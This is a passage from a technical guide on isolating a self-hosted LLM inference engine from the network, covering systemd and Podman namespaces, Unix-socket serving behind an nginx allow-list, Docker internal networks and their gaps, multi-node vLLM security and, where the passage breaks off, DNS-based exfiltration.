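Many operators run the engine as an ordinary service under systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions. They can get a private namespace by adding a few lines to the service's configuration file:

```
[Service]
User=llm
PrivateNetwork=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=
NoNewPrivileges=yes
ProtectKernelTunables=yes
```

`PrivateNetwork=yes` starts the service in a new network namespace with only loopback configured. There is no veth pair to carry packets out of the namespace. The empty `CapabilityBoundingSet=` line prevents the service from acquiring any capability, including CAP_NET_ADMIN and CAP_NET_RAW, and `ProtectKernelTunables=yes` makes the settings under `/proc/sys` read-only.

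Linux Audit demonstrates `PrivateNetwork=yes` with `systemd-run`, a command that starts a temporary service. Inside the service, listing the interfaces shows only `lo`, and a ping to 192.168.1.1 fails with "Network is unreachable", the same error as in the example without a default route.

Two services can share a private namespace through `JoinsNamespaceOf=`, which is useful if a monitoring program needs to query the engine over loopback. `NetworkNamespacePath=` puts a service into a namespace that already exists, such as the one called `engine` above. This setting overrides `PrivateNetwork=yes` if a file contains both, so someone reviewing the file could wrongly conclude that the engine has no network when its namespace has a cable.

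The systemd manual also warns that private networking may be impossible on some systems, and that a service shouldn't depend on it alone for security. McVittie (2023), in *systemd*, took this to mean that systemd would start the service anyway, without the isolation, but he reported a bug in which a service inside an LXC container (another kind of Linux container) didn't start at all. For a confidential engine, failing to start is better than running without isolation, but an operator can't assume the service will fail to start. Running the `systemd-run` test on the machine that will host the engine shows how systemd behaves there.

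`RestrictAddressFamilies=` can add a layer of protection by limiting the types of socket that a service may create. It doesn't affect sockets that another process passes to the service, or those created through io_uring, a newer kernel interface for input and output. It also has no effect on some processor types, including 32-bit x86. These gaps make it too weak to replace a namespace, but it suits an engine that already has no outside interface.

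### A rule that blocks, and an interface that isn't there

Instead of using a namespace, an operator could leave the engine on the host's network and add a firewall rule that drops everything the `llm` account sends except loopback traffic. While the rule works, the engine's connections to the outside fail, just as they would in the namespace.

A network namespace and a firewall rule differ when something goes wrong. A firewall rule is one line in a list that several programs may edit. Some nftables configuration files begin by deleting all existing rules, so reloading one removes any rule an administrator added by hand. A new rule higher in the list can also accept the traffic before the blocking rule applies. In either case the engine can reach the internet again immediately, and the operator can't tell from its behaviour.

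If a namespace has only a loopback interface, deleting a line of configuration cannot connect it to the internet. To put the engine online, someone would have to create a virtual Ethernet (veth) pair, move one end into the namespace, assign addresses, add a default route, turn on forwarding and usually add masquerading. All of that is unlikely to happen by accident. It would take an administrator acting on purpose, an attacker with root on the host, or a flaw in the kernel.

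Firewall rules are still necessary when the engine needs a network interface, for example when a large model runs across several machines that exchange data during each request. The rules can allow one port and block the rest, and they can count or log dropped packets so the operator can see that something tried to get out. They belong on the host's side of the cable or on a separate device, because any process in the engine's namespace that holds CAP_NET_ADMIN can remove rules set there.

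## How can an engine with no network interface still serve users?

An engine with only a loopback interface can still serve users through a Unix socket file. The engine listens on the socket, a program on the host connects to it, and the kernel passes data between them without an IP address or a route.

### Why a file works across namespaces

When a program connects to an IP address, the kernel looks for a route in that program's network namespace. If the program connects to a socket file instead, the kernel finds the file by its path and links the program in memory to the one listening on the socket, without consulting the network namespace. According to Linux man-pages' *unix(7)*, the connecting program needs write permission on the socket file, and the directory's permissions also apply.

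A container normally has its own file system, so the operator has to mount a host directory into it. The socket then appears under one path on the host and another in the container. Both programs must run on the same kernel. If the operator shares the directory with a virtual machine or over a network drive, the socket file may be visible there, but a program there can't connect to it.

A socket file avoids two problems that an abstract socket would cause. According to the Linux manual pages, permissions have no meaning for abstract sockets, and network namespaces isolate them. If an engine in its own namespace listened on an abstract socket, a proxy on the host couldn't reach it. If the engine ran in the host's namespace, any local account could connect.

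Programs can also pass open files, including network connections, through a Unix socket. Any host program that communicates with the engine is therefore part of the isolation boundary, and the operator has to trust it.

### The container at Synacktiv

Synacktiv's server runs llama.cpp with gpt-oss-120b in this way, and Senges gives the configuration in full. A shortened command on the same pattern, with different paths, looks like this:

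```
podman run --network=none --pull=never \
  --userns=keep-id --user=1000:1000 --umask=007 \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --device=nvidia.com/gpu=0 \
  -v /srv/models:/models:ro \
  -v /srv/socks:/run/llm \
  IMAGE --host /run/llm/engine.sock \
  --model /models/MODEL.gguf --no-slots
```

When the `--host` value ends in `.sock`, llama.cpp creates a socket file instead of opening a TCP port.

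`--network=none` gives the container a loopback interface and no other. An ordinary account, `container01`, starts the container, so Podman runs in rootless mode. Rootless Podman normally needs a helper program such as pasta to connect a container to a network, but Synacktiv didn't use one. When Senges ran a test container without the option, Podman failed because it couldn't find pasta, but the same container ran with `--network=none`.

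Without pasta installed, the engine fails to start if someone accidentally deletes `--network=none`, instead of starting with a connection. This safeguard disappears if another package later installs pasta, and it doesn't stop someone from connecting the engine with `--network=host`, which needs no helper.

Podman itself runs on the host, so the option doesn't stop it from downloading a missing image over the host's network. Synacktiv turned off automatic image updates in the service's configuration. The `--pull=never` option in the example goes further by making Podman report an error if the image isn't already on the machine.

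The `:ro` after the model directory makes the weights read-only inside the container. Without it, an attacker who took over the engine could alter the model file, and the change would survive a restart and affect every user. The socket directory is the only host directory the engine can write to.

### Who can open the socket

llama.cpp runs as user 1000 inside the container, and the kernel maps that number to a different one on the host. Synacktiv reserved host numbers 100000 to 101000 for the containers that `container01` starts, and with these settings user 1000 in the container becomes user 101000 on the host. No person or other service uses that number. An attacker who escaped from the container as this user would have neither root's rights nor those of `container01`. With Docker's default settings, root inside a container is also root on the host.

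The socket directory belongs to `container01` and to the group `www-data`, which nginx's worker processes use. Its mode is 770, so the owner and the group have full access and other accounts can't enter. A separate access-control entry admits user 101000, because the engine has to create the socket there. `--umask=007` removes all access to the socket itself for accounts outside its owner and group.

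| Account on the host | Role | Can it connect to the engine? |
|---|---|---|
| `root` | Administrator | Yes, file permissions don't stop it |
| 101000 | The engine | Yes, it owns the socket |
| `www-data` | nginx's workers | Yes, if the socket belongs to this group |
| `container01` | Starts the container | In effect yes, because it can act as 101000 |
| Any other account | None | No, it can't enter the directory |

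Anyone who copies the design may fail to meet the condition for `www-data`. A new file normally takes the group of the process that creates it, here the engine's. Mode 770 would then shut nginx out, and users would see a gateway error. Senges's setup commands give the directory mode 770, but mode 2770 solves the problem because the leading 2 makes new files inherit the directory's group.

Linux grants this access to an account, so any program running under that account has it. If the server also hosts another website under `www-data`, an attacker who breaks into that site can bypass nginx's restrictions by opening the socket directly. The machine should run nothing else under that account.

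A socket file stays on disk after a crash, and the engine can't listen on that path again until something removes the file. Synacktiv's service deletes any leftover file before each start. Its health check only tests whether the socket file exists, so it could pass even if the engine has stopped answering. A request to `/health` through the socket would be a better test.

### From the user to nginx

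Because nginx listens only on loopback, machines on the office network can't connect to it directly, and people there need an SSH account to use the model. The protection is weaker on the server itself, where any local account can connect to a loopback port.

An SSH account often permits more than this one tunnel, but two settings in OpenSSH, the usual SSH server, can restrict it. `PermitOpen 127.0.0.1:80` limits where users' tunnels can lead, and `AllowTcpForwarding local` stops users from opening reverse tunnels, which could give programs on the server a path to a user's machine and from there to the internet. The engine couldn't use a reverse tunnel, because its container has its own loopback and can't reach the host's.

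The chain of relays hides which user sent a request. llama.cpp receives every request from nginx, and nginx receives every request from the server's own loopback address. To find out who sent a particular prompt, an operator has to compare nginx's log with the SSH records or add a login at the proxy.

### The permitted routes

Nginx permits eleven combinations of method and path. Six are GET requests for the chat page, health checks, the server's properties and the list of models. The other five are POST requests that submit a prompt in one of several formats.

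Checking the HTTP method matters because the same path can do different things depending on the method. In llama.cpp, a GET request to `/props` reads the server's properties, while a POST request can change them if the operator has enabled that function. Synacktiv's list allows only the GET request.

The `/slots` path, which once leaked prompt data, shows why the list is necessary even without an internet connection. llama.cpp handles simultaneous requests in slots, each with its own space for a conversation, and Synacktiv's engine has four. The `/slots` monitoring function reports what each slot is doing, so any user could have read source code or client documents a colleague had just submitted.

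llama.cpp's developers have since removed the prompts from the normal output, but a debugging variable, `LLAMA_SERVER_SLOTS_DEBUG=1`, brings them back. Senges demonstrates this by retrieving a prompt that asks for a security review of some code. Synacktiv both leaves the path off the list and starts the engine with `--no-slots`. If someone later drops that option while debugging, nginx still refuses the request.

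An allow-list of request paths has to suit the engine. For vLLM, an operator might permit `/v1/chat/completions`, `/v1/models` and `/health`, which leaves out `/pause` and `/update_weights`. The list doesn't filter the contents of permitted requests, and the operator needs to review it after an upgrade because a new version can add functions to a path already on the list.

nginx can also leave traces of confidential prompts. By default it writes a request to a temporary file on disk when the body is too large for its memory buffer, and a prompt with several source files easily exceeds that. Setting `proxy_request_buffering off` makes nginx pass the text on as it arrives.

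### What the design leaves out

Synacktiv kept the first version small, without an agent, retrieval (looking up company documents to add to a prompt), custom training or connectors to other systems. Senges expects later versions to add several of these and says each will reopen security questions.

Retrieval and agents can be added without giving the engine a network interface. A retrieval program can search the documents on the host and send the relevant passages through nginx as part of an ordinary prompt. An agent can also use the model through nginx while its commands run in a separate sandbox. However, each added program has its own connections and handles the same confidential text as the engine.

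Senges also doesn't claim that the container would stop a sophisticated attacker. The container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug could let an attacker out, and Synacktiv can't audit parts of the graphics software because they are closed source. A virtual machine with direct access to the GPU would probably isolate the engine better, but Synacktiv decided against it because it would lower performance, be harder to manage and make upgrades laborious.

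That seems a reasonable tradeoff on a server that already has no internet access, though this judgment is based on the design and configuration. Senges reports speed measurements but no attempt to break out of the finished container.

### One engine on several GPUs

Synacktiv avoids splitting an engine across several GPUs by giving each team its own card in a server that has room for four. gpt-oss-120b fits on one 96 GB card with enough memory left for four long conversations. A larger model may need several cards, and then the parts of the engine have to exchange data during every answer.

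vLLM often divides a model by tensor parallelism. Each GPU holds a slice of a layer's weights and computes part of the result, and the GPUs combine their parts before going on. A separate worker process controls each GPU. On one machine, this needs three kinds of local communication, none of which requires an outside interface.

**Loopback connections.** The workers use TCP to find one another and coordinate. A listing in the forum thread *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)* shows one engine process with several ports open on the loopback address 127.0.0.2 and another open on every interface. Some of these ports are open even when users connect through a socket file. With `--network=none`, loopback is the only interface, so other machines and containers can't reach the open port that vLLM's maintainers warn about. The operator can check the workers' address in vLLM's debug log,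 after `distributed_init_method=tcp://`, and correct it with `VLLM_HOST_IP`.

**Direct transfers between GPUs.** vLLM moves the partial results with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, when possible, NCCL lets one GPU access another's memory directly, over NVLink or the machine's PCIe bus. It reads the hardware layout from `/sys`, so the container must include that directory. NVIDIA also explains that NCCL uses loopback for network connections only if it finds no better interface. Loopback is the only interface here, but the operator can set `NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME=lo` to make the choice explicit.

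**Shared memory.** If the GPUs can't access each other's memory, NCCL passes the data through shared memory on the host. It uses the network only if someone has disabled shared memory too. Containers get little shared memory by default, and NCCL fails at start-up if there isn't enough. NVIDIA's *Runtime and MPI issues* suggests running the container with `--shm-size=1g` and `--ulimit memlock=-1`.

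vLLM's instructions offer `--ipc=host` as an alternative and use it in their Podman example. That option lets the container use the host's shared memory, which could open a path for data between the engine and programs on the host. `--shm-size` enlarges the container's private memory instead, so it is the better choice for an isolated engine.

Recent versions of NCCL also try a newer way of allocating shared memory first, which Docker blocks unless the operator adds the `SYS_NICE` capability. NCCL doesn't strictly need this capability. From version 2.26.5, it detects the failure and falls back to the older method. In earlier versions, the operator can set `NCCL_CUMEM_HOST_ENABLE=0` to use the older method. NVIDIA recommends making the newer method work because it is more reliable when communication breaks off, so withholding the capability has a small drawback.

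Since version 2.23, NCCL has also relied on unified memory, a feature of NVIDIA's driver that lets programs share memory between the processor and the GPU. *Fix vLLM pod crashes at NCCL init with operation not supported*, a support note from the software company H2O.ai, describes vLLM working on a single GPU but crashing at start-up on several virtual GPUs until an administrator enabled unified memory. Synacktiv left the feature out by running llama.cpp on Vulkan, a general graphics and computing interface. An engine that uses NCCL must keep both unified memory and a device file that every GPU user on the machine shares.

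If the model is too large for one machine, the workers need a real network between machines, and `--network=none` is no longer an option.

### A socket or an internal Docker network

Docker has the same `none` option as Podman. Docker's *Network drivers* describes it as completely isolating a container from the host and other containers. This applies only to networking, so a mounted directory is still a connection. The main alternative is an internal network.

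| | No interface, with a Unix socket | Internal Docker network |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Set up a shared directory, user numbers and permissions, and remove old socket files | Create the network and attach the engine and a proxy |
| Compatibility | Needs an engine that can listen on a socket, or a relay, and doesn't work for services in Docker's Swarm mode | Works with any engine that listens on a port |
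| Who can reach the engine | Accounts with write permission on the socket | Every container on the network, on any port where the engine listens, and often the host |
| What the engine can contact | Sockets in the directories mounted into its container | Other containers on the network, and often services on the host |

vLLM can listen on a Unix socket if the operator gives the socket's path with the `--uds` option, and it then ignores the usual host and port settings. For an engine without such an option, the operator can run a small relay such as socat in the same network namespace. The relay listens on the socket file and passes requests to the engine's port on loopback.

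The last row of the table gives the strongest reason to choose a socket. On an internal network, a compromised engine can try to connect to everything else on that network, including a container that is also connected to the internet. With a socket, the engine can answer requests from nginx but has no network address to contact. It can still put data into those answers, so a socket limits where data can go but doesn't prevent every leak.

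An internal network is easier to manage when many services use the model or the software changes often. An operator can also combine an internal network with a socket by attaching only the proxy to the network and mounting the socket directory in the proxy and engine containers. Other services then connect to the proxy by name and port, while the engine has no network interface.

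## What does a Docker internal network block, and what stays reachable?

An internal network suits an operator who wants to keep the engine in Docker and let other containers use it over an ordinary port. The operator creates the network with one option, `--internal`, which removes the containers' path to the internet. The containers can still reach one another on every port and, by default, reach services on the host.

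### Two kinds of bridge network

Docker connects the containers on one machine through a bridge. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, the host and the other containers on an ordinary bridge network have unrestricted access to each container on that network. Outside machines and containers on other networks can reach only published ports, which are those the operator has mapped to a port on the host. Masquerading gives every container outbound access.

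According to Docker, containers on a network created with `docker network create --internal inside` get no default route, and firewall rules drop all traffic to or from other networks. On a bridge network, a process with CAP_NET_ADMIN could add a default route inside its container, but it couldn't delete the firewall rules, because Docker creates them in the host's network namespace. If a firewall reload removes the rules, a container without CAP_NET_ADMIN still has no default route.

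The second measure depends on Docker being allowed to manage the firewall. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that setting `iptables` or `ip6tables` to `false` in Docker's configuration prevents it from creating most of its rules. On such a host, little besides the missing route protects an internal network.

The table shows Docker's defaults, assuming the operator hasn't added firewall rules. The last column is for a stricter setting called isolated gateway mode.

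| Connection | Ordinary bridge | Internal network | Internal network in isolated mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine to the internet | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Engine to containers on its own network | Open on every port | Open on every port | Open on every port |
| Engine to containers on other networks | Published ports only | Blocked | Blocked |
| Engine to services on the host | Open | Open at the gateway address | Blocked |
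| Host to the engine | Open | Open | Blocked |

### An engine behind a proxy, in Compose

Docker Compose starts a group of containers from one file. A network in that file becomes internal through the `internal` attribute, as the security company Mondoo notes in *CVE-2024-29018*. In this example, the engine is only on the internal network, and an nginx reverse proxy is on both that network and an ordinary one:

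```
services:
  engine:
    image: ENGINE_IMAGE
    pull_policy: never
    command: --host 0.0.0.0 --port 8000 --model /models/MODEL.gguf
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    volumes: ["/srv/models:/models:ro"]
    networks: [inside]

  proxy:
    image: NGINX_IMAGE
    depends_on: [engine]
    ports: ["127.0.0.1:8080:80"]
    sysctls:
      net.ipv4.ip_forward: 0
    volumes: ["./llm.conf:/etc/nginx/conf.d/default.conf:ro"]
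    networks: [inside, outside]

networks:
  inside:
    internal: true
    driver_opts:
      com.docker.network.bridge.name: br-llm-in
  outside:
    driver_opts:
      com.docker.network.bridge.name: br-llm-out
```

The file leaves out the GPU settings. llama.cpp has to listen on 0.0.0.0 here because the proxy can't reach its container's loopback. The bridge names are optional, but they make firewall rules easier to write.

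The file `llm.conf` contains nginx's allow-list:

```
server {
  listen 80;
  location = /v1/chat/completions { proxy_pass http://engine:8000; }
  location = /v1/models           { proxy_pass http://engine:8000; }
  location /                      { return 403; }
}
```

### Following four connections

Suppose Docker gives the internal network addresses beginning with 172.20. The host's address on that bridge, the gateway address, is 172.20.0.1. The engine has 172.20.0.2. The proxy has 172.20.0.3 on the internal network and 172.21.0.2 on the ordinary network.

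To reach the engine, a client program on the server connects to 127.0.0.1:8080, and Docker passes the connection to port 80 of the nginx proxy. nginx checks the request path and opens a second connection to port 8000 of the engine, using the address it looked up by name at startup. Both containers are on the internal network, so this connection crosses the bridge without a gateway. The response returns over the same two connections.

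If the engine tries to connect to an internet address such as 203.0.113.7, the kernel finds no route and returns "Network is unreachable". If an attacker added a default route, the packet would reach the host, where Docker's rules would drop it. DNS lookups can take a different path because Docker's resolver can make them for the container. Before version 25.0.5 of Moby, the open-source project behind Docker Engine, the resolver forwarded lookups from internal networks to outside servers under some host settings.

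**Engine to a service on the host.** If a PostgreSQL database on the host listens on all addresses at port 5432, the engine can connect to it at 172.20.0.1:5432. The engine needs no default route, because that address is in its own subnet. Docker's rules for internal networks don't block the connection either, because they cover packets that the host forwards, and these packets are addressed to the host.

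The database may still require a password, but a web proxy on the host often doesn't. If the proxy listens on all addresses, the engine can use it to reach the internet. A Docker management port without authentication would be worse, because anyone who can use it can start a container with full access to the host.

A host firewall may not stop containers from reaching services on the host. On systems that use firewalld, a common firewall manager, Docker puts all its bridge interfaces in a zone that accepts incoming traffic by default. An operator who closes port 5432 to the office network may therefore still leave it open to every container.

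The engine can connect to port 80 on the proxy, which listens on both of its networks. With the configuration above, this is harmless because nginx either refuses the request or sends it back to the engine, so the engine can't use the proxy to reach any other destination.

An nginx proxy that the engine can reach could give it access to the internet if the proxy's configuration contained `proxy_pass http://$http_host;`, which takes the destination from the request. nginx would then fetch pages from any site named in the engine's request, using the proxy's own route to the internet. A general-purpose web proxy such as Squid has a similar effect unless an allow-list limits it. The internal network would still block direct connections, so a test that tried to reach the internet directly from the engine would fail as expected and miss the route through the proxy.

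The engine never needs to call the proxy, so the operator can block those calls. If the internal network has a fixed subnet, the operator can make nginx refuse requests from it by adding `deny 172.20.0.0/16;` and `allow all;` to the configuration.

### What the proxy container can reach

A container on two networks can also route packets between them, bypassing nginx, if forwarding is on in the container's network namespace. A new namespace normally copies the host's IPv4 forwarding setting, which Docker turns on, so containers often start with forwarding enabled. The `sysctls` line in the example turns it off in the proxy. To send packets this way, the engine would also need CAP_NET_ADMIN to add a route through the proxy, or CAP_NET_RAW to write the packets itself. The `cap_drop` line removes both capabilities.

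The reverse proxy accepts connections from users and has no reason to open connections to anything but the engine. Yet the ordinary network gives it a default route and masquerading, which let it reach the internet. If a compromised engine exploited a bug in nginx through a malformed response, the attacker's code would be running in a container with internet access.

The operator can close this path with a rule in `DOCKER-USER`, the firewall chain that Docker reserves for an administrator's own rules and processes before most of its own:

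```
iptables -I DOCKER-USER -i br-llm-out \
    -m conntrack --ctstate NEW -j DROP
```

The rule drops new connections from the proxy to other machines. Replies to users still pass because they belong to connections users opened. If the ordinary network also has IPv6, it needs the same rule in `ip6tables`. The rule doesn't cover connections from the proxy to the host itself, which go through the `INPUT` chain instead.

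### Removing the host's address

To close the gateway address, an operator can block new connections from the internal network to the host:

```
iptables -I INPUT -i br-llm-in -m conntrack --ctstate NEW -j DROP
```

The host can still connect to the engine, which is useful if the reverse proxy runs directly on the host. But the block depends on one rule in the host's firewall, which other programs may edit.

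Version 28 of Docker Engine, which Docker (2025) released on 19 February of that year, brought an alternative called isolated gateway mode. According to Docker's *Port publishing and mapping*, the bridge of an internal network normally has an address, which lets processes on the host access the network and lets containers reach host services that listen on that address or on all addresses. In isolated mode, Docker gives the bridge no address. The mode works only together with `--internal`:

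```
  inside:
    internal: true
    driver_opts:
      com.docker.network.bridge.name: br-llm-in
      com.docker.network.bridge.gateway_mode_ipv4: isolated
```

An internal network with IPv6 needs `gateway_mode_ipv6` set to `isolated` as well. Both options apply when a network is created, so the operator should remove an existing network and create it again. Afterwards, `ip addr show br-llm-in` on the host should list no address from the container subnet. The operator should also check that output for IPv6 addresses, since the kernel can assign a link-local one by itself.

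In the Compose example, isolated mode doesn't interfere with serving, because the bridge doesn't need its own IP address to carry packets between the engine and the proxy. However, a proxy or monitoring program on the host can no longer reach the engine by its IP address. An operator can still query the engine from the host with `docker exec`, which runs a command inside the container.

If the proxy runs in a container, isolated mode is the better choice because it removes the address the engine would connect to, and no later firewall change can restore it. If the proxy runs on the host, the firewall rule is the practical option. A Unix socket would also work there and wouldn't need the internal network.

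Docker's older `inhibit_ipv4` option also leaves the bridge without an IPv4 address. It is for operators who want to configure the gateway address by hand, for example after adding a physical network card to the bridge. It isn't meant as a security setting, so a colleague who sees it may reasonably assume the address is missing by mistake.

### Publishing a port

If the operator writes `8080:80` in the proxy's `ports` line without an address, Docker opens port 8080 on every address of the host, exposing it to the outside world as well as the host. The example limits the port to 127.0.0.1, so remote users need an SSH tunnel, as at Synacktiv. Before Docker 28.0.0, machines on the same network switch could reach even a port published on 127.0.0.1.

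Ubuntu's firewall tool, ufw, doesn't protect a published port, because Docker redirects the port's traffic before it reaches ufw's rules. If an administrator blocks port 8080 in ufw, the rule appears in ufw's list, but other machines can still connect. To make accidental exposure less likely, an operator can set 127.0.0.1 as the default address for published ports on all of a host's user-defined bridge networks.

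Publishing the engine's own port has no benefit and may expose it to outside users. Docker's rules drop traffic that arrives at an internal network from elsewhere, and Docker generally sets up no port mapping for a container that has only an internal network. It would be unwise to rely on this, because the host can still connect to the container, and Docker sometimes publishes ports through a small relay program on the host, whose connections would look like the host's own. If such a relay were running, outside users could bypass nginx and its allow-list. The safest course is to leave `ports` out of the engine's entry and confirm with `docker port` that it has no mapping.

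### When someone attaches a second network

An administrator can connect a running container to another network with one command:

```
docker network connect bridge ENGINE_CONTAINER
```

An administrator might connect the engine to `bridge`, Docker's default network, to install a debugging tool and forget to disconnect it. Because `bridge` isn't an internal network, the engine immediately gets a default route along with the second interface, without a restart. The Compose file still shows the engine on an internal network only.

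Deleting the engine's `networks` line from the Compose file also gives the engine internet access, because Compose then attaches the container to the project's default network. The `internal: true` line stays in the file but applies to a network the engine no longer uses.

Connecting a container to one ordinary network undoes its isolation, however many internal networks it is also on. Docker's source code, in a copy that Google hosts, skips internal networks when it checks whether a container needs a default gateway, so an engine connected only to two internal networks should still have no route to the internet.

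A container with several ordinary networks has only one default gateway at a time. Docker chooses it and may choose a different one whenever the container's connections change, unless the operator sets `gw-priority`. If a proxy has one ordinary network leading to the office and another leading to the internet, a firewall rule on one bridge may therefore stop applying after an unrelated change. Setting the priority only determines which gateway the container uses and can't deny it a gateway.

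Docker creates no firewall rules for macvlan, ipvlan or host networking. A macvlan network makes a container appear as a separate device on the office network, and ipvlan also connects containers to outside networks. Adding the inference engine to a second network of one of these types therefore exposes it to the office network, and Docker doesn't filter traffic in either direction.

### Every port is open inside the network

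Docker treats containers on the same user-defined network as trusted, so it doesn't filter traffic between them by port. The `EXPOSE` line in an image and the `expose` line in a Compose file only record which ports a program uses, and they don't close the others.

Other containers on the internal network can bypass the allow-list. For example, a monitoring container added to `inside` can call the engine directly on port 8000, including every path that nginx would refuse. If the engine is vLLM, the monitoring container could pause it or, depending on the configuration, change its weights.

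vLLM's traffic between its own processes is even less protected than its web server. The PyTorch component that coordinates its workers accepts connections without checks, and the project's security guide adds that it sends messages unencrypted and has no authorization protocol, for performance reasons. vLLM uses this component even on a single host, so any container on the same Docker network may be able to connect to its port.

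Whether other containers can reach the engine's other ports depends on the configuration. The ports for data-parallel coordination and for transfers of the KV cache (the stored intermediate results of a prompt) use 127.0.0.1 by default, so other containers can't reach them. vLLM's optional gRPC interface, a second way to send requests, listens on the same address as the web server. If the engine listens on 0.0.0.0 so that the proxy can reach it, everything else on the network can reach the gRPC interface too. It has no authentication, so any caller can generate text, pause the engine or, in some setups, shut it down.

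The guide recommends a firewall that blocks every incoming connection except those to the web server's port. On a Docker network, the simplest equivalent is to put only the engine and its proxy on the internal network. Programs that use the model can share a second internal network with the proxy, so their requests have to pass through the proxy's allow-list. Setting `VLLM_HOST_IP=127.0.0.1` should keep a single-machine engine's coordination traffic on loopback, though the operator needs to check which ports are listening.

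Docker can also block traffic between containers with the bridge option `enable_icc=false`. That doesn't suit this design because it would stop the proxy from reaching the engine directly.

Some operators run a helper container with `--network container:` followed by the engine's name, so that the two containers share one set of network interfaces. The helper can then reach everything the engine serves on loopback. If one of the shared interfaces is on an ordinary network, the engine also has internet access. A reverse proxy should never share the engine's interfaces, because the proxy needs a connection to an ordinary network and the engine must not have one.

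### Docker without root

Like Podman, Docker has a rootless mode, in which an ordinary user account runs the Docker daemon (the background service that manages containers). The daemon and its containers then run in a separate network namespace. A helper such as pasta relays their outside traffic through ordinary connections on the host that belong to that account.

An internal network still works in this mode, but Docker's bridges and firewall rules are in the daemon's namespace instead of the host's, so an administrator who lists the host's firewall rules won't see them. The `DOCKER-USER` and `INPUT` rules above would have no effect if added on the host, because no packet there arrives on `br-llm-in` or `br-llm-out`. Any existing company rule that restricts traffic by Docker interface would also have no effect there.

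On the host, the containers' outgoing traffic looks like that of any other program the account runs, so a rule can match the account instead:

```
iptables -I OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner llm ! -o lo \
    -m conntrack --ctstate NEW -j REJECT
```

This rule blocks new connections from everything `llm` runs, including the Docker daemon. The daemon can no longer download images, which is probably an advantage for an isolated engine. The rule still allows connections to the host's own services because they travel over loopback. IPv6 needs a separate copy of the rule.

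Rootless mode reduces the exposure at the gateway address. In the example, 172.20.0.1 would belong to the daemon's namespace, so a database that listens on all of the host's addresses wouldn't be listening there. A process on the host also can't connect directly to the engine's address, so nginx running on the host couldn't forward requests to 172.20.0.2.

### An engine spread over several hosts

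A bridge network covers only one machine. If a model needs the GPUs of several machines, the parts of the engine have to communicate over the network between them, and the operator has to isolate that network as well.

Docker's own solution is an overlay network, which connects containers on different hosts as if they were on one network. It requires Swarm mode, Docker's system for managing a group of hosts. An overlay network has an unexpected default. Docker also connects each container on it to a bridge network that provides external connectivity. Creating a separate overlay network for the engine doesn't isolate it unless the operator adds `--internal`:

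```
docker network create -d overlay --internal \
    --opt encrypted=true engine-net
```

By default, only Swarm services can join this network. The `--attachable` option lets manually started containers join too. Docker leaves it off so that someone with access to one worker machine can't start a container there and connect it to a service's network. The option should stay off if the engine's internal ports have no authentication.

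If the proxy runs as a Swarm service, Docker always exposes its published ports on all of the host's addresses, whatever the default address setting. Unlike in the Compose example, the port can't be limited to loopback, so a separate firewall has to control who can connect.

Overlay traffic isn't encrypted unless the operator asks for it, and recent releases have fixed several faults in the encryption. Docker (2026) lists these in the release notes for version 29:

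- Version 29.8.2 fixed a flaw that let unprivileged users on one Swarm machine inject forged data into encrypted overlay networks on others.
- Version 29.9.0 fixed an error that could send traffic to some machines unencrypted. The receiving machine dropped that traffic, so the exposure was limited to one-way messages and the first packets of connections that never completed.
- Version 29.9.3 restored encryption and protection against forged traffic that could disappear after firewalld cleared Docker's rules.

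An operator who relies on overlay encryption should therefore run at least 29.9.3.

The encryption matters because vLLM doesn't encrypt traffic between machines itself. Its maintainers describe all communication between nodes in a multi-node deployment as insecure by default and tell operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. Two published vulnerabilities show what an intruder on that network could do. In the first, described in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202*, vLLM opened a socket on all interfaces. Anyone with network access could read data from it, which could reveal users' requests to the model.

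The second could have let an attacker run code. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* explains that secondary machines received data from the primary machine and decoded it with pickle, which can run commands here as it can in a model file. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* records that vLLM's developers decided not to fix this because the repair would have been invasive and the flaw affected only the older V0 engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still using that setup to secure the network. The current V1 engine doesn't have the flaw, but PyTorch's unauthenticated connections remain.

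Many operators will prefer a dedicated private network between the GPU machines, with its own network cards and switch, because an encrypted overlay slows down exchanges that happen for every token. The private network needs no router or default route. Each machine's `VLLM_HOST_IP` should be its address on that network, and a firewall on each machine should accept the engine's internal ports only from the other machines in the group. A private network doesn't encrypt traffic, so if company policy requires encryption in transit, the operator has to add it with something like IPsec.

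Operators often run such engines with `--network host`, which gives the container the host's own interfaces and avoids the overhead of a virtual network. The engine then has the same network access as the machine, so `--internal` can't isolate it. The isolation has to come from the machine's routes, its firewall and the switch. Some clusters also use RDMA, which lets network cards copy data directly between the memories of different machines. RDMA traffic can bypass the kernel's firewall, so it has to be restricted at the switch.

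Some multi-node deployments of vLLM use Ray, a program that distributes work across machines. vLLM treats a whole Ray cluster as one trust domain, because anyone who can submit a job to Ray can run code on every machine in it. vLLM's newer Ray component copies nearly all of the first machine's environment variables, including access tokens and cloud keys, to the workers. Operators can list variables to exclude, but keeping those credentials off an isolated engine is simpler. Only administrators should have access to Ray's client port and dashboard, and the proxy should have no path to either.

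## Can data leave through name lookups when packets are blocked?

Data can leave through name lookups if a program outside the container makes the lookup for it. A container on an internal network can't send packets to the internet, but it can ask Docker's resolver to look up a name that contains data. If the resolver forwards the query, the data reaches a server on the internet.

### Following one lookup

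Suppose a program in a container on an ordinary Docker network asks for the address of files.example.com.

1. The program's system library reads `/etc/resolv.conf`, which names 127.0.0.11 as the server to ask. This is Docker's embedded resolver, a part of the Docker daemon that answers inside the container's network namespace.
2. The embedded resolver checks whether the name belongs to another container on the same network. If it does, the resolver answers and the lookup ends there.
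3. For any other name, the embedded resolver forwards the question to the DNS servers configured on the host, as Docker explains. On many Linux machines, the configured server is a small forwarding program on the host's own loopback, such as systemd-resolved at 127.0.0.53.
4. The host's resolver passes the question to a larger resolver, usually at the company or its internet provider.
5. The larger resolver asks the authoritative server for example.com, which is the server that the domain's owner has made responsible for its names.
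6. The answer returns along the same chain.

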